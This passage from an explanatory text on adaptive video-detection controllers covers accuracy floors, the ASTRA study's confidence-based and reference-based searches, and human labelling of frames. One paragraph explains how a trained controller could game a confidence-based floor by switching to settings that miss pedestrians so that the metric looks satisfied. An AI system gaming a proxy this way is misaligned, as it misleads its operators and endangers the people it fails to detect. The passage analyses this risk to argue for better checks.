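For most detection controllers, a multiplier on average delay seems a better first choice than a non-linear score, because the controller can reach every useful average by mixing settings. Tchebycheff scoring and thresholds make more sense when the result on each frame has to be a reasonable compromise.

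### An accuracy floor without labels

None of these methods makes a poor detection measure safer. A limit is easier to interpret than a weight, but someone still has to choose it. In *ASTRA*, Ghasemi, Kostic and colleagues (2026) tested an accuracy floor on video of a Manhattan intersection. Once a minute, their system searched 12 combinations of resolution and frame rate for the fastest one with an accuracy of at least 0.85. They chose that floor by trial, finding that lower values harmed pedestrian detection and higher ones slowed the system.

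One version of the search used the detector's confidence scores in place of accuracy. It missed the floor about 75% of the time with two cameras, 85% with four and 90% with eight. Another version briefly ran the detector at the highest resolution and frame rate and treated the output as the correct answer. It met the floor more than 90% of the time.

The confidence-based search failed even though it involved no training that could have taught it to inflate the scores. Training would reward a controller for inflating them. In the earlier example of a car detected at 0.95 and nine pedestrians at 0.7, average confidence is 0.725. With a floor of 0.85, the multiplier rises, which increases the reward for switching to a setting that misses the pedestrians. After the switch, only the car is detected, so average confidence is 0.95 and the multiplier falls as if the requirement had been met. A fixed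 weight would also reward the switch, but the reward would not grow while confidence was below the floor.

Ghasemi and colleagues' reference check needs only about one second of full-quality video per camera each minute, and the whole adaptation process used around 2% of GPU capacity per camera. Like Gao and colleagues' reference answers, the check cannot show what the detector misses at full quality, so an operator who sets an accuracy floor also needs people to label a sample of frames.
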